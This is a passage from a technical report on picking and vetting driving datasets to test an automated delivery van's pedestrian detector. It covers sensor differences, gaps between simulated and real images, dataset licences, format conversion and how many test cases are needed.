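A detector that combines camera, lidar and radar needs recordings from all three at the same time, which rules out BDD100K and every other camera-only dataset. The lane dataset DET comes from a dynamic vision sensor, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking ordinary pictures, so it is of no use to a team with a normal camera.

Even matching types of sensor can differ a great deal. *Towards Safer Cities* lists one lidar for nuScenes, six for TruckScenes and ten for TruckDrive. A lidar detector that expects the sparse scans of a single sensor may behave differently when it gets six times as many. With cameras, the angle of view and the resolution determine how large a person appears:

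height in pixels = focal length in pixels × height in metres ÷ distance in metres

KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels and nuScenes' front camera about 1,270. A person 1.7 metres tall and 60 metres away is therefore about 20 pixels tall in KITTI and 36 in nuScenes. KITTI's benchmark does not score people under 25 pixels tall, so it would leave this person out. If the van's camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the same person is 57 pixels tall, and both datasets would make the detector look worse at long range than it is. The tester can correct for this by comparing people of equal height in pixels instead of at equal distances.

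Sensor position matters too, and not only between cars and trucks. Yoo and colleagues cite work in which even small changes in sensor placement lowered performance considerably. *DriveE2E* notes that when two automated cars at the same junction have different sensors, a model developed for one often performs worse on the other.

Such differences make a dataset less useful for testing the van's camera detector but don't rule it out, provided the tester also scores the detector on dry images from the same camera. For a lidar detector or a system that combines sensors, the mismatch more often rules the dataset out. If the company plans to fit the same detector to several vehicles, testing it on datasets from different sensors can show whether it still works when the sensor changes.

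### Whether rendered images give the same results as real ones

A simulator could supply the fog and darkness that the van's grid lacks, but the results may not hold on the road. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator is easier than reality and hides failures, from false alarms, when failures appear only in the simulator. Tang and colleagues do not measure the realism of SYNTHIA (over 220,000 images of a virtual city) or GTA5 (24,966 frames from a video game). Other groups have run the same networks on real images and matching artificial ones.

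Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny drives in a commercial simulator and matched 92 of them to stretches of the Udacity test video with similar steering angles. They compared each network's average error on the two versions and called the results consistent if the errors differed by no more than 2.5 degrees. Results were consistent for 96% of the pairs with the network Autumn, 97% with Komanda and 66% with Chauffeur. The group concluded that simulated images can reliably replace real ones. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reached the same conclusion with two of the networks.

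However, 2.5 degrees is a generous limit. Across the whole real test video, the networks' average errors were 0.9 degrees (Autumn), 1.0 (Komanda) and 1.4 (Chauffeur). Autumn's error could almost quadruple in the simulator and the result would still count as consistent. For Chauffeur, the average difference between the real and simulated versions was 2.0 degrees, more than its error on real images. In all of Chauffeur's inconsistent cases, the simulated version had the larger error, so the simulator would have raised false alarms. The group suspects that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. The comparison covered only sunny weather, so it provides little evidence about simulated fog.

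Object detectors seem to lose more. For *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), researchers rebuilt recorded drives from two South Korean districts in a simulator, with the vehicles in the same places. They also used a generative model to make the rendered frames look like photographs. They ran three detectors, all trained on real images, on each version. These are the mAP scores for cars, buses and trucks, in percent:

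| Detector | Real frames | Rendered frames | Rendered, then made to look real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors lost roughly half of their score on the rendered frames. PETR was seven points ahead of DETR3D on real frames but slightly behind it on the frames made to look real, so a company choosing between them on the synthetic data would have picked the wrong one. Appearance was only part of the reason for the lower scores, because the corners of the rebuilt vehicles were on average more than half a metre from the real ones and the scoring used the real positions.

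Images that software reconstructs from the original recording come closer. In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), replacing the camera images of Waymo scenes with rendered reconstructions lowered an end-to-end model's perception scores only slightly. But a reconstruction has the same weather as the recording, so it cannot by itself give the van's team a foggy night.

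*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) compared real Cityscapes images with synthetic versions generated from their pixel labels. A segmentation network's scores varied in much the same way across the two sets, and images that scored low in one tended to score low in the other. Such synthetic images could therefore help a tester find scenes worth checking, even if the network's average score on them is lower than on real images.

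The choice of synthetic dataset also affects the result. *How much real data do we actually need* (2019) found that the same detectors, trained on real driving images, scored much higher on the synthetic dataset 7D than on other synthetic ones. A poor score on one synthetic dataset may therefore be due more to its rendering than to the detector.

Lidar simulations can have gaps too. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examined digital copies of two real sites with roadside lidars. The copies contained no walking pedestrians, and their bounding boxes were tighter than those in the real annotations. Simulated scans had about 220,000 points each, compared with 50,000 in the real test scans. The missing pedestrians would be the worst fault for the van's team, because the test could not reveal a detector's failure to detect them and would give false confidence.

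Even equal scores on real and artificial images do not prove that a network handles both in the same way. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested three fixed models on KITTI images and artificial counterparts from ten image generators. One model predicts steering, one finds the drivable area and one finds lane lines. For each image, software searched for a small change that would shift the model's output, and the changed pixels showed what the output depended on. A steering model might, for example, give the same angle for both images but rely on lane edges in the real one and on a rendering fault in the sky in the other.

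Similar outputs or a close visual likeness were at best a weak guide to whether a model relied on the same parts of both images. This finding covers three models and a small set of scenes, and Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that the method for finding the important pixels is noisy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a detector whose scores match in clear weather will also match in simulated fog.

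The van's team could check a simulator by comparing its own detector's results on real scenes and on rendered copies of them. KITTI and Virtual KITTI, the best-known such pair, are unsuitable because the virtual version contains vehicles but no pedestrians. The team would have to rebuild a few dozen real scenes in the simulator, with people in them.

### What a fixed recording cannot show

Ul Haq and colleagues also measured how often an offline test and a closed-loop test give the same verdict. They ran 90 simulated scenarios, chosen by pairwise testing. A network passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre, and the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. The two limits are meant to be equivalent because a heading 2.5 degrees off moves a car about one metre sideways over 22.5 metres. A car at 30 km/h travels that distance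 in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

For the three networks, the offline and closed-loop verdicts differed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios. Overall, 83% of the closed-loop runs failed. When the network had passed offline, 77% still failed, so an offline pass hardly improved the odds. Offline failures predicted the closed-loop result much better, since 74 of the 76 also failed in the closed loop. The other two stayed just within the limit because the road was short. The failure rates are so high partly because the scenarios included rain and snow, while the networks came from a competition with sunny test data. A stricter offline limit changed the counts,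 but many disagreements remained.

A pedestrian detector does not steer, so its errors do not build up in the same way, but a fixed recording still cannot show some of their consequences. Suppose the human driver in a recording saw a pedestrian 40 metres away and braked. The later images are all taken from a slowing car. If the van's detector missed the person for the first second, the van would still be at full speed, and its next images would show the person closer and larger than in the recording. An offline test cannot show whether the detector would then have detected the person in time. Besides the overall miss rate, the tester can count how many frames in a row the detector misses the same person, since ten consecutive misses are usually more dangerous than ten scattered ones.

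For planners, the recorded path is the main limitation. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers rendered views from positions that the recording car had not visited. A planner trained on real data scored clearly lower on these views, although its perception of the scene hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar positions, which a test using only the recorded views would not have revealed.

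Closed-loop tests have errors too. Tang and colleagues describe a comparison in which 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in a simulator led to collisions on a real track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in the simulator were also safe on the track. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around two indoor tracks and repeated the tests with some or all of the parts simulated. Differences in what the sensors saw affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The tests that came closest to the real failures added virtual obstacles to real sensor data. Real images therefore remain valuable in closed-loop tests, but a model car indoors is only a rough guide to how a van would behave in traffic.

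### What each component needs

The van's team can use the table below to rule out unsuitable datasets before checking which weather and roads they cover. The datasets listed as examples have the right kind of labels but may not cover the right conditions.

| Component | Annotations needed | Recordings needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or pedestrian detection, camera | a box and class for every road user in view | single images from a similar camera | BDD100K, Zenseact |
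| Object detection, lidar | three-dimensional boxes | scans with a similar number and pattern of points | nuScenes, *DrivIng* |
| Segmentation | a class for every pixel | single images | Cityscapes, ACDC |
| Lane detection | lines or masks for the markings | forward-facing camera | CULane, BDD100K |
| Traffic-sign or traffic-light recognition | the class or colour of each one | images sharp enough to show it | GTSRB, Bosch Small Traffic Lights |
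| Tracking | boxes that follow each object through consecutive frames | continuous sequences | nuScenes, Waymo Open |
| Localisation | the car's exact position | lidar or camera sequences, usually with a map | Boreas |
| Trajectory prediction | paths of several seconds for each road user | drone, roadside or vehicle data, ideally with a map | rounD, openDD |
| Planning | road users' paths and the human driver's path | a map, and a simulator for the closed loop | nuPlan |
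| End-to-end steering | the steering angle for each image | continuous video, and a simulator for the closed loop | Udacity |

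## Access, licences, formats and upkeep

A dataset can have the right weather, roads and labels and still go unused. Yoo and colleagues trace this to four barriers. Relevant datasets are hard to find, many are too small or too thinly annotated to be useful alone, their makers often stop maintaining them, and each takes a lot of work to fit into existing software. Authors also have a reason to prefer benchmarks that reviewers know. The paper illustrates these barriers but does not measure how much each matters. Many licences also forbid commercial use, which limits what companies can use.

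### Finding a dataset

Small research groups often release data without a project page or a talk at a major conference, so few people hear of it. Even for a well-known dataset, a tester may have to gather details of the sensors, labels, weather and licence from a paper, a code repository and a download page.

Gamerdinger and colleagues searched over 100 papers and found more than 40 lane detection datasets. The earlier surveys they compare cover between 6 and 25 each, so a tester who relied on the longest one would have missed at least 15 datasets.

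Several people keep lists of driving datasets, but the lists are scattered too. *Ad-datasets* (2022) presents a searchable website, which Bogdoll later published as a list. The paper also refers to two other lists on GitHub, a wiki from the European FOT-Net project, and Google's dataset search. Yoo and colleagues have published the list from their survey, and it is longer than any other list described here.

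The van's testers need to search datasets by condition, for example for annotated pedestrians on rainy European streets at night. Yoo and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a searchable record of its location, sensors, weather, scene types, labels and licence. To be useful for testing, the record would also have to state how much data there is for each condition. Otherwise, a search for "rain" could return both Waymo Open, which has hardly any, and Zenseact, which has plenty, and would not save the testers much work.

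### Too small or thinly annotated

Datasets of rare conditions are often far smaller than nuScenes or Waymo Open. Gamerdinger and colleagues exclude four lane datasets with between 116 and 2,000 frames because they are too small to train a modern network. They also advise against VIL100, which has some fog, because of its small size.

Those are reasons not to train on a dataset, but testing requires far fewer images. TRoM, one of the four rejected datasets, has some frames with rain or fog, which could reveal that a lane detector loses the markings on a wet road. These frames can't show that the detector works reliably in rain, because the team recorded them all in Beijing in a single month, so the rain comes from a few days at most.

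A tester can combine small datasets. Five datasets with 12 separate night drives each would give 60 drives, one more than the van's testers need. But the result would apply to a mixture of cities and cameras, and someone would have to convert five formats into one.

Missing labels are a bigger obstacle. Yoo and colleagues cite an Indian dataset that has boxes around road users but not their paths, which makes it useless for planning research. If the publisher also withholds the raw recordings, nobody else can add the paths. Yoo and colleagues suggest treating recording and annotation as separate contributions, so that one group can label what another has filmed. OpenLane already does this by adding lane labels to Waymo's images.

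NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset of about 1,100 clips from its large dataset, includes three-dimensional boxes estimated by software. The van's team could correct these boxes by hand, which is usually quicker than drawing new ones, but the subset covers only 6.3 of the full dataset's 1,700 hours.

### Datasets that testers cannot download

Gamerdinger and colleagues could review fewer than half of the lane datasets they found, for various reasons. Some teams never released their data, OpenDenseLane is not directly available outside China, and one collection has no labels.

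The missing datasets include much of the bad weather. These real recordings contain rain, and the review lists all of them as unavailable:

| Dataset | Frames | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DSDLDE | 33,323 | United States and South Korea, rain and snowfall, day and night |
| VPGNet | 21,097 | Seoul, about 23% rain and about 10% night |
| TTLane | 13,200 | city streets, sun and rain, filmed by about 200 drivers with phones |
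| DIML | 8,033 | South Korean highways, rural roads and cities, about 12% rain, some night |
| Unnamed, 2017 | 2,045 | Chinese highways, one of five videos on a rainy day |

At least five of the unavailable datasets show rain, compared with four of the 17 real ones that testers can get. DIML would be the most useful of these for the van because its roughly 960 rainy frames may include rural roads, a combination the review doesn't mention for any available real dataset. The team could write to the researchers who made DIML, but might get no answer.

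ApolloScape, a large and well-known dataset, has been unavailable since January 2025. Surveys differ on whether it contains rain. Gamerdinger and colleagues report none in the lane part, but anyone without a copy can no longer check the rest of the images for rain or repeat old tests that used the data.

Yoo and colleagues attribute such losses to how research groups work. The people who made a dataset also have to pay for storage, repair links, update the documentation and correct labels, but students graduate and grants end. Puddle-1000, the collection of flooded-road images, disappeared when its storage service closed. A dataset can also become unusable while its files are still online if its scoring code no longer runs with current software. Before planning a test around a little-known dataset, the van's team should therefore download all of it, run the code, and keep a copy if the licence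 permits.

### What licences allow a company to do

Many dataset publishers give no clear terms of use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) surveyed public image datasets and found that many had no known licence. Others had only an informal request for a citation or a note forbidding commercial use. A company that finds no licence should not assume it has permission.

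Clear licence terms are often restrictive. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) lists Oxford RobotCar as closed to commercial use, and a dashcam dataset from the company Nexar as open only to individuals taking part in its competition. The terms for the datasets below come from the KITTI and Zenseact teams, Argoverse's *Terms and Conditions*, Motional's *Creating safe streets and smarter driverless vehicles with nuScenes*, the Waymo Open licence (2025), Torc Robotics' *Commercial Use Policy* (2026) for TruckDrive, and NVIDIA's licence.

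| Dataset | Main terms | Can a company test its product on it? |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | non-commercial Creative Commons licence | no |
| Argoverse | non-commercial Creative Commons licence | no |
| nuScenes | free for academic use | with a commercial licence |
| Waymo Open | research, teaching and published benchmarks | probably only with a commercial licence |
| TruckDrive | non-commercial use | with a commercial licence, even for internal research |
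| NVIDIA | internal development of automated vehicles "using NVIDIA technology" | yes, within those limits |
| Zenseact | Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use | yes, with attribution |

Torc and Waymo both let companies test models on their datasets and publish the scores in research papers, but they restrict commercial use. Torc requires a commercial licence if a company also uses TruckDrive scores to guide its own product. Waymo excludes anything aimed mainly at commercial advantage, which probably rules out an internal test of the van's detector.

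The Waymo licence also prohibits using a model trained on Waymo Open to operate a vehicle, so the van's team should ask what data any bought-in detector was trained on. Users must agree not to sue Waymo for infringing rights in anything they develop with the dataset, which may deter companies with patents to protect.

NVIDIA permits commercial use, but several of its terms affect a safety test:

- The licence expires 12 months after the download, and the user must then destroy all copies. NVIDIA can also ask users to replace their data with a newer version. The van's team may therefore be unable to repeat last year's test on exactly the same frames.
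- The dataset and any benchmarking results "relating to the Dataset" are confidential. Read literally, this would stop the company from showing its miss rate to a regulator. Researchers, some of them at NVIDIA, have published scores on the data, so the company may not read the clause so strictly, but it is worth asking.
- Users may not label the age of anyone in the recordings. The team therefore could not report separately how often its detector misses children.

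Licences also limit how datasets can be combined. Argoverse's licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence, while NVIDIA forbids passing on its data. So a company could not publish a combined set of rainy night scenes from the two, even if it had permission to use both.

These restrictions do little to explain why academic papers neglect many datasets. KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open limit commercial use, but university researchers can use them freely, and they are among the most cited datasets. For the van, however, the licences are a strong reason to choose Zenseact, which also has the night, rain and fog data the team needs.

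### Privacy

Street recordings show faces and number plates, and Yoo and colleagues point out that they can also reveal where people live and how they travel. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally treats such details as personal data when they can be traced to someone, and often gives people the right to have their data erased. About half of NVIDIA's clips come from EU countries.

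NVIDIA passes some of its privacy duties on to users, who must report recordings that are not properly anonymised, help with requests from people who appear in the recordings, and delete the dataset if NVIDIA tells them to. A test set can therefore change or disappear after a company has reported results on it.

Privacy has also kept some useful recordings from being released at all, such as the crash videos from the American 100-Car study.

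### What a converter has to reconcile

A tester who wants to run one detector on several datasets has to convert them to a common format. Format differences are hardest to spot when the converted data still looks plausible.

**Coordinates.** Many datasets give positions relative to the vehicle as distances forward, left and up, in that order. Camera coordinates usually run right, down and forward. A person 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left, at camera height, is at (20, 3, 0) in vehicle coordinates and (-3, 0, 20) in camera coordinates. A program that reads the camera coordinates as vehicle coordinates would make the obvious error of placing the person 3 metres behind the car and 20 metres in the air.

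Differences in the reference point of a box cause subtler errors. *Tri3D*, a conversion library, takes an object's position to be the centre of its box, but KITTI gives the centre of the bottom face. If a converter overlooks this, a pedestrian's box sinks by half its height. The overlap between the sunken box and a perfect detection is then half a box, and their union is one and a half boxes, so the IoU is 0.33. At a limit of 0.5, a perfect detector would be scored as missing every pedestrian.

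**Class lists.** Dauner, Charraut and colleagues (2026) found in *123D* that Waymo's annotators label people on e-scooters as pedestrians, while annotators for Argoverse 2 and KITTI-360 draw separate boxes for the rider and the two-wheeler. A converter can merge such classes but cannot separate ones that are already combined. The van's pedestrian score on Waymo Open would therefore include e-scooter riders.

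**Frame rates.** The sensors and the labels run at different speeds:

| Dataset | Camera images per second | Lidar scans per second | Labelled moments per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Waymo Open | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Argoverse 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| nuPlan | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| NVIDIA | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Waymo Open labels ten frames a second and nuScenes labels two, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in ten labelled frames in a row has missed them for one second in Waymo Open but five seconds in nuScenes. Testers should therefore count missed time instead of missed frames. They also need to match camera images to lidar scans by time. At 12 images a second, the nearest image can be up to 42 milliseconds from a lidar scan, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 60 centimetres in that time.

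### What 123D unifies and what it leaves out

123D, by Dauner and colleagues, is free software that converts eight real driving datasets, and synthetic data from the CARLA simulator, to one format. One command downloads a dataset and converts it. The software stores each sensor's data with its original timestamps, instead of forcing everything to one rate, and keeps the original labels alongside a shared set of classes. For nuScenes, it can also fill in boxes between the labelled moments, which raises the label rate from two to ten times a second. Nobody drew these extra boxes, so testers should not assume they are as reliable as the original ones.

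The eight datasets contain more than 3,300 hours of driving, but people annotated only about 19 of those hours. Software produced any bounding boxes in the rest, and these are visibly less steady. They jump from frame to frame, so road users often seem to accelerate abruptly.

The first version left out radar, labels for individual pixels and recordings from trucks. The *123D* release of September 2026 supports all three, though the pixel labels are experimental. It still has no standard field for weather or time of day, so users cannot search for rainy night scenes unless they add those labels themselves. It also does not support BDD100K, Zenseact, Seeing Through Fog or ACDC, the datasets that cover the most of the van's difficult conditions. The van's team would have to write converters for these, though the project provides templates.

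Putting datasets in a common format does not make scores on them comparable. Dauner and colleagues trained two camera detectors to find vehicles, using the same number of frames from each of five datasets. On the dataset used for training, the detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, they mostly scored between 0.10 and 0.46. Training on a mixture of all five closed most of the gaps, but the detectors still scored poorly on three datasets that were not in the mixture. A low score on an unfamiliar dataset may therefore be due more to its cameras than to its weather.

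Better documentation, hosting and formats may not be enough to bring neglected datasets into use. Yoo and colleagues consider common standards necessary, but doubt that separate groups will keep to them without a shared platform that provides templates and search. They credit 123D with reducing the engineering work, but note that it does not help people find datasets or contribute to them.

### Why authors choose familiar benchmarks

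A researcher who wants to compare a new detector with five existing ones on nuScenes can copy their published scores into a table. Using a little-known dataset means getting all five detectors running, perhaps retraining them, and convincing reviewers that the comparison is fair. The familiar benchmark takes less time, and reviewers can see at once whether the result is good.

Each new paper that uses a benchmark adds another score to compare with, which makes the benchmark more attractive. Yoo and colleagues describe this incentive but don't measure it, for example by checking how reviewers treat papers that use unfamiliar data. They also point out that researchers get credit mainly for publications, so someone who corrects labels or repairs a download link gets little credit.

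Dataset rankings can count popularity as a merit. Gamerdinger and colleagues score 15 lane datasets on variety, annotations, sensors, size and citations, with citations making up 10% of the total. SnowyLane, the simulated dataset of snow-covered roads, came out in 2025 and ranks fifth with no citations. It would rank third if it had as many citations as BDD100K.

### Whether low use is a sign of low quality

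Some datasets may go unused because the popular ones are more reliable. This is plausible, since a dataset that hundreds of groups have used has had many people looking for its errors.

The lane review's scores offer a rough check on the quality-filter argument. Once the part of each score based on citations is removed, the 15 datasets' scores have almost no relation to how often papers cite them (a rank correlation of about -0.05). TuSimple has the second-most citations but ranks 14th. In this group, at least, researchers did not settle on the datasets with the most variety, labels and sensors. But the scores do not cover label accuracy, which matters most to the argument, and older datasets have had longer to collect citations.

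A dataset may be little used because it is poor or because it is good but specialised, so Yoo and colleagues want a shared platform that shows quality through user ratings, download counts, published uses, documentation and technical checks. The technical checks seem the most useful, because ratings and downloads would probably favour datasets that are already popular.

Two tests could help show whether datasets go unused because their labels are poor or because they take work to convert. In the first, annotators would relabel random frames from popular and neglected datasets without seeing the published boxes. If the neglected datasets had clearly more errors, that would suggest neglect was filtering out poorer data. The second would use 123D's addition of TruckDrive in September 2026. Researchers could compare TruckDrive's use over the next few years with that of similar datasets that the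 software does not support. A clear rise would suggest that the work of conversion had been holding people back.

A team considering a dataset can check its labels on a small sample. Suppose two people label 200 random frames and agree on 300 pedestrians, but the published labels omit 30 of them. A perfect detector would appear to raise 30 false alarms on those frames, so the team would have to correct the labels before using the dataset.

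## A worked selection, and what to do about missing conditions

The delivery van's full grid has 144 cells, which is too many for a first test. Suppose the testers begin with the camera-based pedestrian detector on urban streets, by day and at night, in dry weather and in rain, and in light and dense traffic. That makes eight cells (2 × 2 × 2). They call traffic dense when at least ten road users are within 50 metres of the van, leave out dawn and dusk, and score only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall.

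### Eight candidates and five checks

The testers list eight datasets from real roads. Dry daytime images are easy to find, so a dataset must include night or rain to stay on the list. It also needs boxes around the pedestrians, a camera reasonably like the van's, a licence that lets a company test its product, and a working download. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the numbers of annotated people below, and Tu and colleagues give the shares for Zenseact. A dash means that the testers stopped before checking that item.

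| Candidate | Conditions | Annotations | Camera | Licence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | only dry days: **out** | – | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | night and rain | no public boxes: **out** | – | – | – |
| nuImages | night and rain | about 165,600 people | yes | commercial licence needed: **out** unless bought | – |
| EuroCity Persons | night and wet weather | about 171,100 people | yes | unconfirmed: **on hold** | – |
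| BDD100K | night and rain | about 109,800 people | low resolution | unconfirmed: **on hold** | – |
| NightOwls | night | pedestrian boxes | yes | unconfirmed: **on hold** | – |
| ApolloScape | – | – | – | – | offline since January 2025: **out** |
| Zenseact | 15.7% rain, 19.0% night | pedestrian boxes | wide-angle | allows commercial use | **in** |

ApolloScape shows why it saves time to try the download first. If that fails, the other four checks are wasted work.

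No dataset fails because of its camera alone, but two need care. BDD100K's images are only 1280 × 720 pixels, so many distant pedestrians fall below the 50-pixel limit. Zenseact's wide-angle lens distorts the edges of the picture, so the testers have to correct the images or score only the middle.

Licence terms hold up four datasets. nuImages comes from the publisher of nuScenes, which requires companies to buy a commercial licence. For the other three, the company asks the publishers for written permission and uses nothing until it has it. University researchers might well prefer EuroCity Persons for its range of European cities. According to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), its annotators also marked which way people were facing and tagged the images.

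Only Zenseact is left for the company. Before counting anything, the testers confirm that nobody trained the detector on it, and relabel a small sample to check the published bounding boxes.

### How many cases show a low miss rate

A case here is one pedestrian, whom the detector either finds or misses. Suppose it misses a share *p* of all pedestrians in a cell. It then finds any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* independent ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no misses, they can rule out every value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves

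(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses among 300 independent pedestrians, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. (The exact minimum is 299 pedestrians.) One miss among *n* pedestrians raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the testers would need about 475 pedestrians to show a miss rate below 1%, and about 630 with two misses.

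Current detectors miss far more than 1% of pedestrians in single images. YOLO11m found only 36% of those in the ACDC night images. The rule is therefore most useful for planning, since it gives the best result a cell of a given size could show. Once there are misses, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases. If the detector misses 60 of 300 pedestrians, the miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%.

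A different bound needs fewer images but promises less. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose a detector's confidence limit so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget. Their condition is

*n* ÷ (*n* + 1) × average share missed + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ budget

With no misses, 99 images satisfy this for a limit of 1%. The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of test images, whereas the 300 cases give 95% confidence about one detector. Both calculations assume that the test images resemble a random sample of the conditions the detector will meet.

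### Why successive frames are not separate cases

At Waymo Open's ten labelled frames a second, 300 frames take only 30 seconds to record. If the detector finds a man under a street lamp in one frame, it will almost certainly find him in the next. The 300 frames then contain little more information than one. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set of frames is worth:

effective cases = frames ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

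Here *m* is the number of frames per scene, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene. If the 300 frames come from three scenes and *r* is 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.9, or about 90, which leaves 3.3 effective cases. Three cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 63%.

Counting pedestrians instead of frames removes most of this problem, but people in one scene still share the same light, rain and camera. If 300 pedestrians come from 30 scenes of ten people each, and *r* is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 107 independent cases. The simplest remedy is to draw one pedestrian at random from each scene and count scenes. This discards some data, but the testers don't have to estimate *r*.

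The scenes should also come from different days. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather persists for minutes, so the images a car records in one shower are not a random sample of rainy conditions.

### Counting the eight cells

A script can count the cases from Zenseact's frame data. As an illustration, suppose 40% of the estimated 3,000 rainy night frames show urban streets (1,200), a fifth of those have dense traffic (240), and half of those include a pedestrian who is tall enough (120). If a third of these were taken too close to another frame, 80 cases are left.

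The table applies the same assumptions to the other cells, except that only a tenth of the frames with light traffic include a suitable pedestrian.

| Cell | Cases | Lowest upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day, dense traffic | 1,650 | 0.2% |
| Dry day, light traffic | 1,320 | 0.2% |
| Rainy day, dense traffic | 320 | 0.9% |
| Rainy day, light traffic | 260 | 1.2% |
| Dry night, dense traffic | 400 | 0.8% |
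| Dry night, light traffic | 320 | 0.9% |
| Rainy night, dense traffic | 80 | 3.8% |
| Rainy night, light traffic | 60 | 5.0% |

A dataset of 100,000 frames therefore has fewer than 300 cases in three of the eight cells. The real counts for rain are probably lower still, because fewer people walk in the rain. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes the same problem with fog, which tends to keep both cars and pedestrians off the streets. A cell for dense traffic in fog may therefore stay empty no matter how long a team records.

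The testers need about 460 more cases for the two rainy night cells. They can take them from other datasets, alter the images they have, simulate the scenes or record new ones.

### Joining datasets

If Berkeley agrees, the testers can add the 286 rainy night images from BDD100K's validation set. The whole dataset averages about 1.4 annotated people per image, but many images contain nobody, so this would add well under 286 cases.

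Researchers have combined datasets before. Mohamed and Huang describe one group that combined 3,000 images from KITTI, Udacity and an Indian dataset. Another group took 1,000 photographs in two Chinese cities and added foggy images from BDD100K, Oxford RobotCar and ApolloScape.

The added images are real, but a score on the mixture can mislead. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in dry weather and 15% in rain on dataset A. On dataset B, which has a poorer camera, it misses 30% and 35%. Rain adds five points in both. If A supplies 900 of the 1,000 dry cases and B supplies 900 of the 1,000 rainy ones, the detector misses 12% in dry weather and 33% in rain on the combined set, so rain appears to add 21 points. The testers should therefore take dry images from every dataset that supplies rainy ones, and report the datasets separately.

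123D found large differences of this kind between datasets in its tests. They matter less for finding failures than for estimating the van's miss rate.

### Artificial rain, fog and darkness

Software can add weather to clear-weather images from the van's own camera and keep the original labels. Whether the results match real weather depends on the method and the condition.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation models on Cityscapes images with standard artificial distortions and on real bad-weather and night images from ACDC. Models' average scores on the distorted images correlated fairly well with their scores on ACDC (0.76). The correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 for fog. Scores on images with a brightness filter had a correlation of 0.27 with scores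 on real night images, which is unsurprising because the filter makes images lighter.

A high correlation means that models which do well on one set tend to do well on the other, but their scores on the two sets can still differ. If every detector missed twice as many people in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated miss rate would be half the true one. Images with artificial snow can therefore help the van's testers choose between detectors, but not estimate how often the chosen one will miss people in real snow.

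For rain, wet roads seem to matter more than falling drops. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) adds reflections to the road, then puddles, fog and streaks of rain. Reflections lowered segmentation scores more than the other wet-road effects. The paper also compares four ways of simulating rain with real rain from ACDC. One older method lowered scores far more than real rain did, and two others left them close to the clear-weather level. The paper's own method came close to real rain for one of three models but lowered scores more than real rain for the other two, especially at high intensities.

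A test with artificial rain can therefore be too hard or too easy, depending on the software and the model. The comparison is limited because the ACDC images also come from different streets and often show drops on the lens, which the new method leaves out. The comparison covers only daylight, so the van's rainy nights remain untested.

There is better evidence for using artificial darkness. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested a person detector on raw sensor images, which record how much light reached each pixel. On the real images, the scores hardly changed with brightness, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test appeared in very low light, with under 100 electrons per pixel on average. The group then darkened the images of 500 well-lit people step by step, adding the noise that the sensor would produce. The mean average precision fell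 from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10, and below about 3.5 the detector found nobody. The experiment kept the camera's gain fixed, whereas a real camera would usually raise it in the dark.

They also checked the method against real dark images, matching people by size and brightness. Most scores on the simulated and real images were statistically indistinguishable. The exceptions came when detections had to overlap the annotated boxes very closely, perhaps because annotators draw boxes less accurately in real darkness. Dimming every pixel without adding the noise gave a poorer match.

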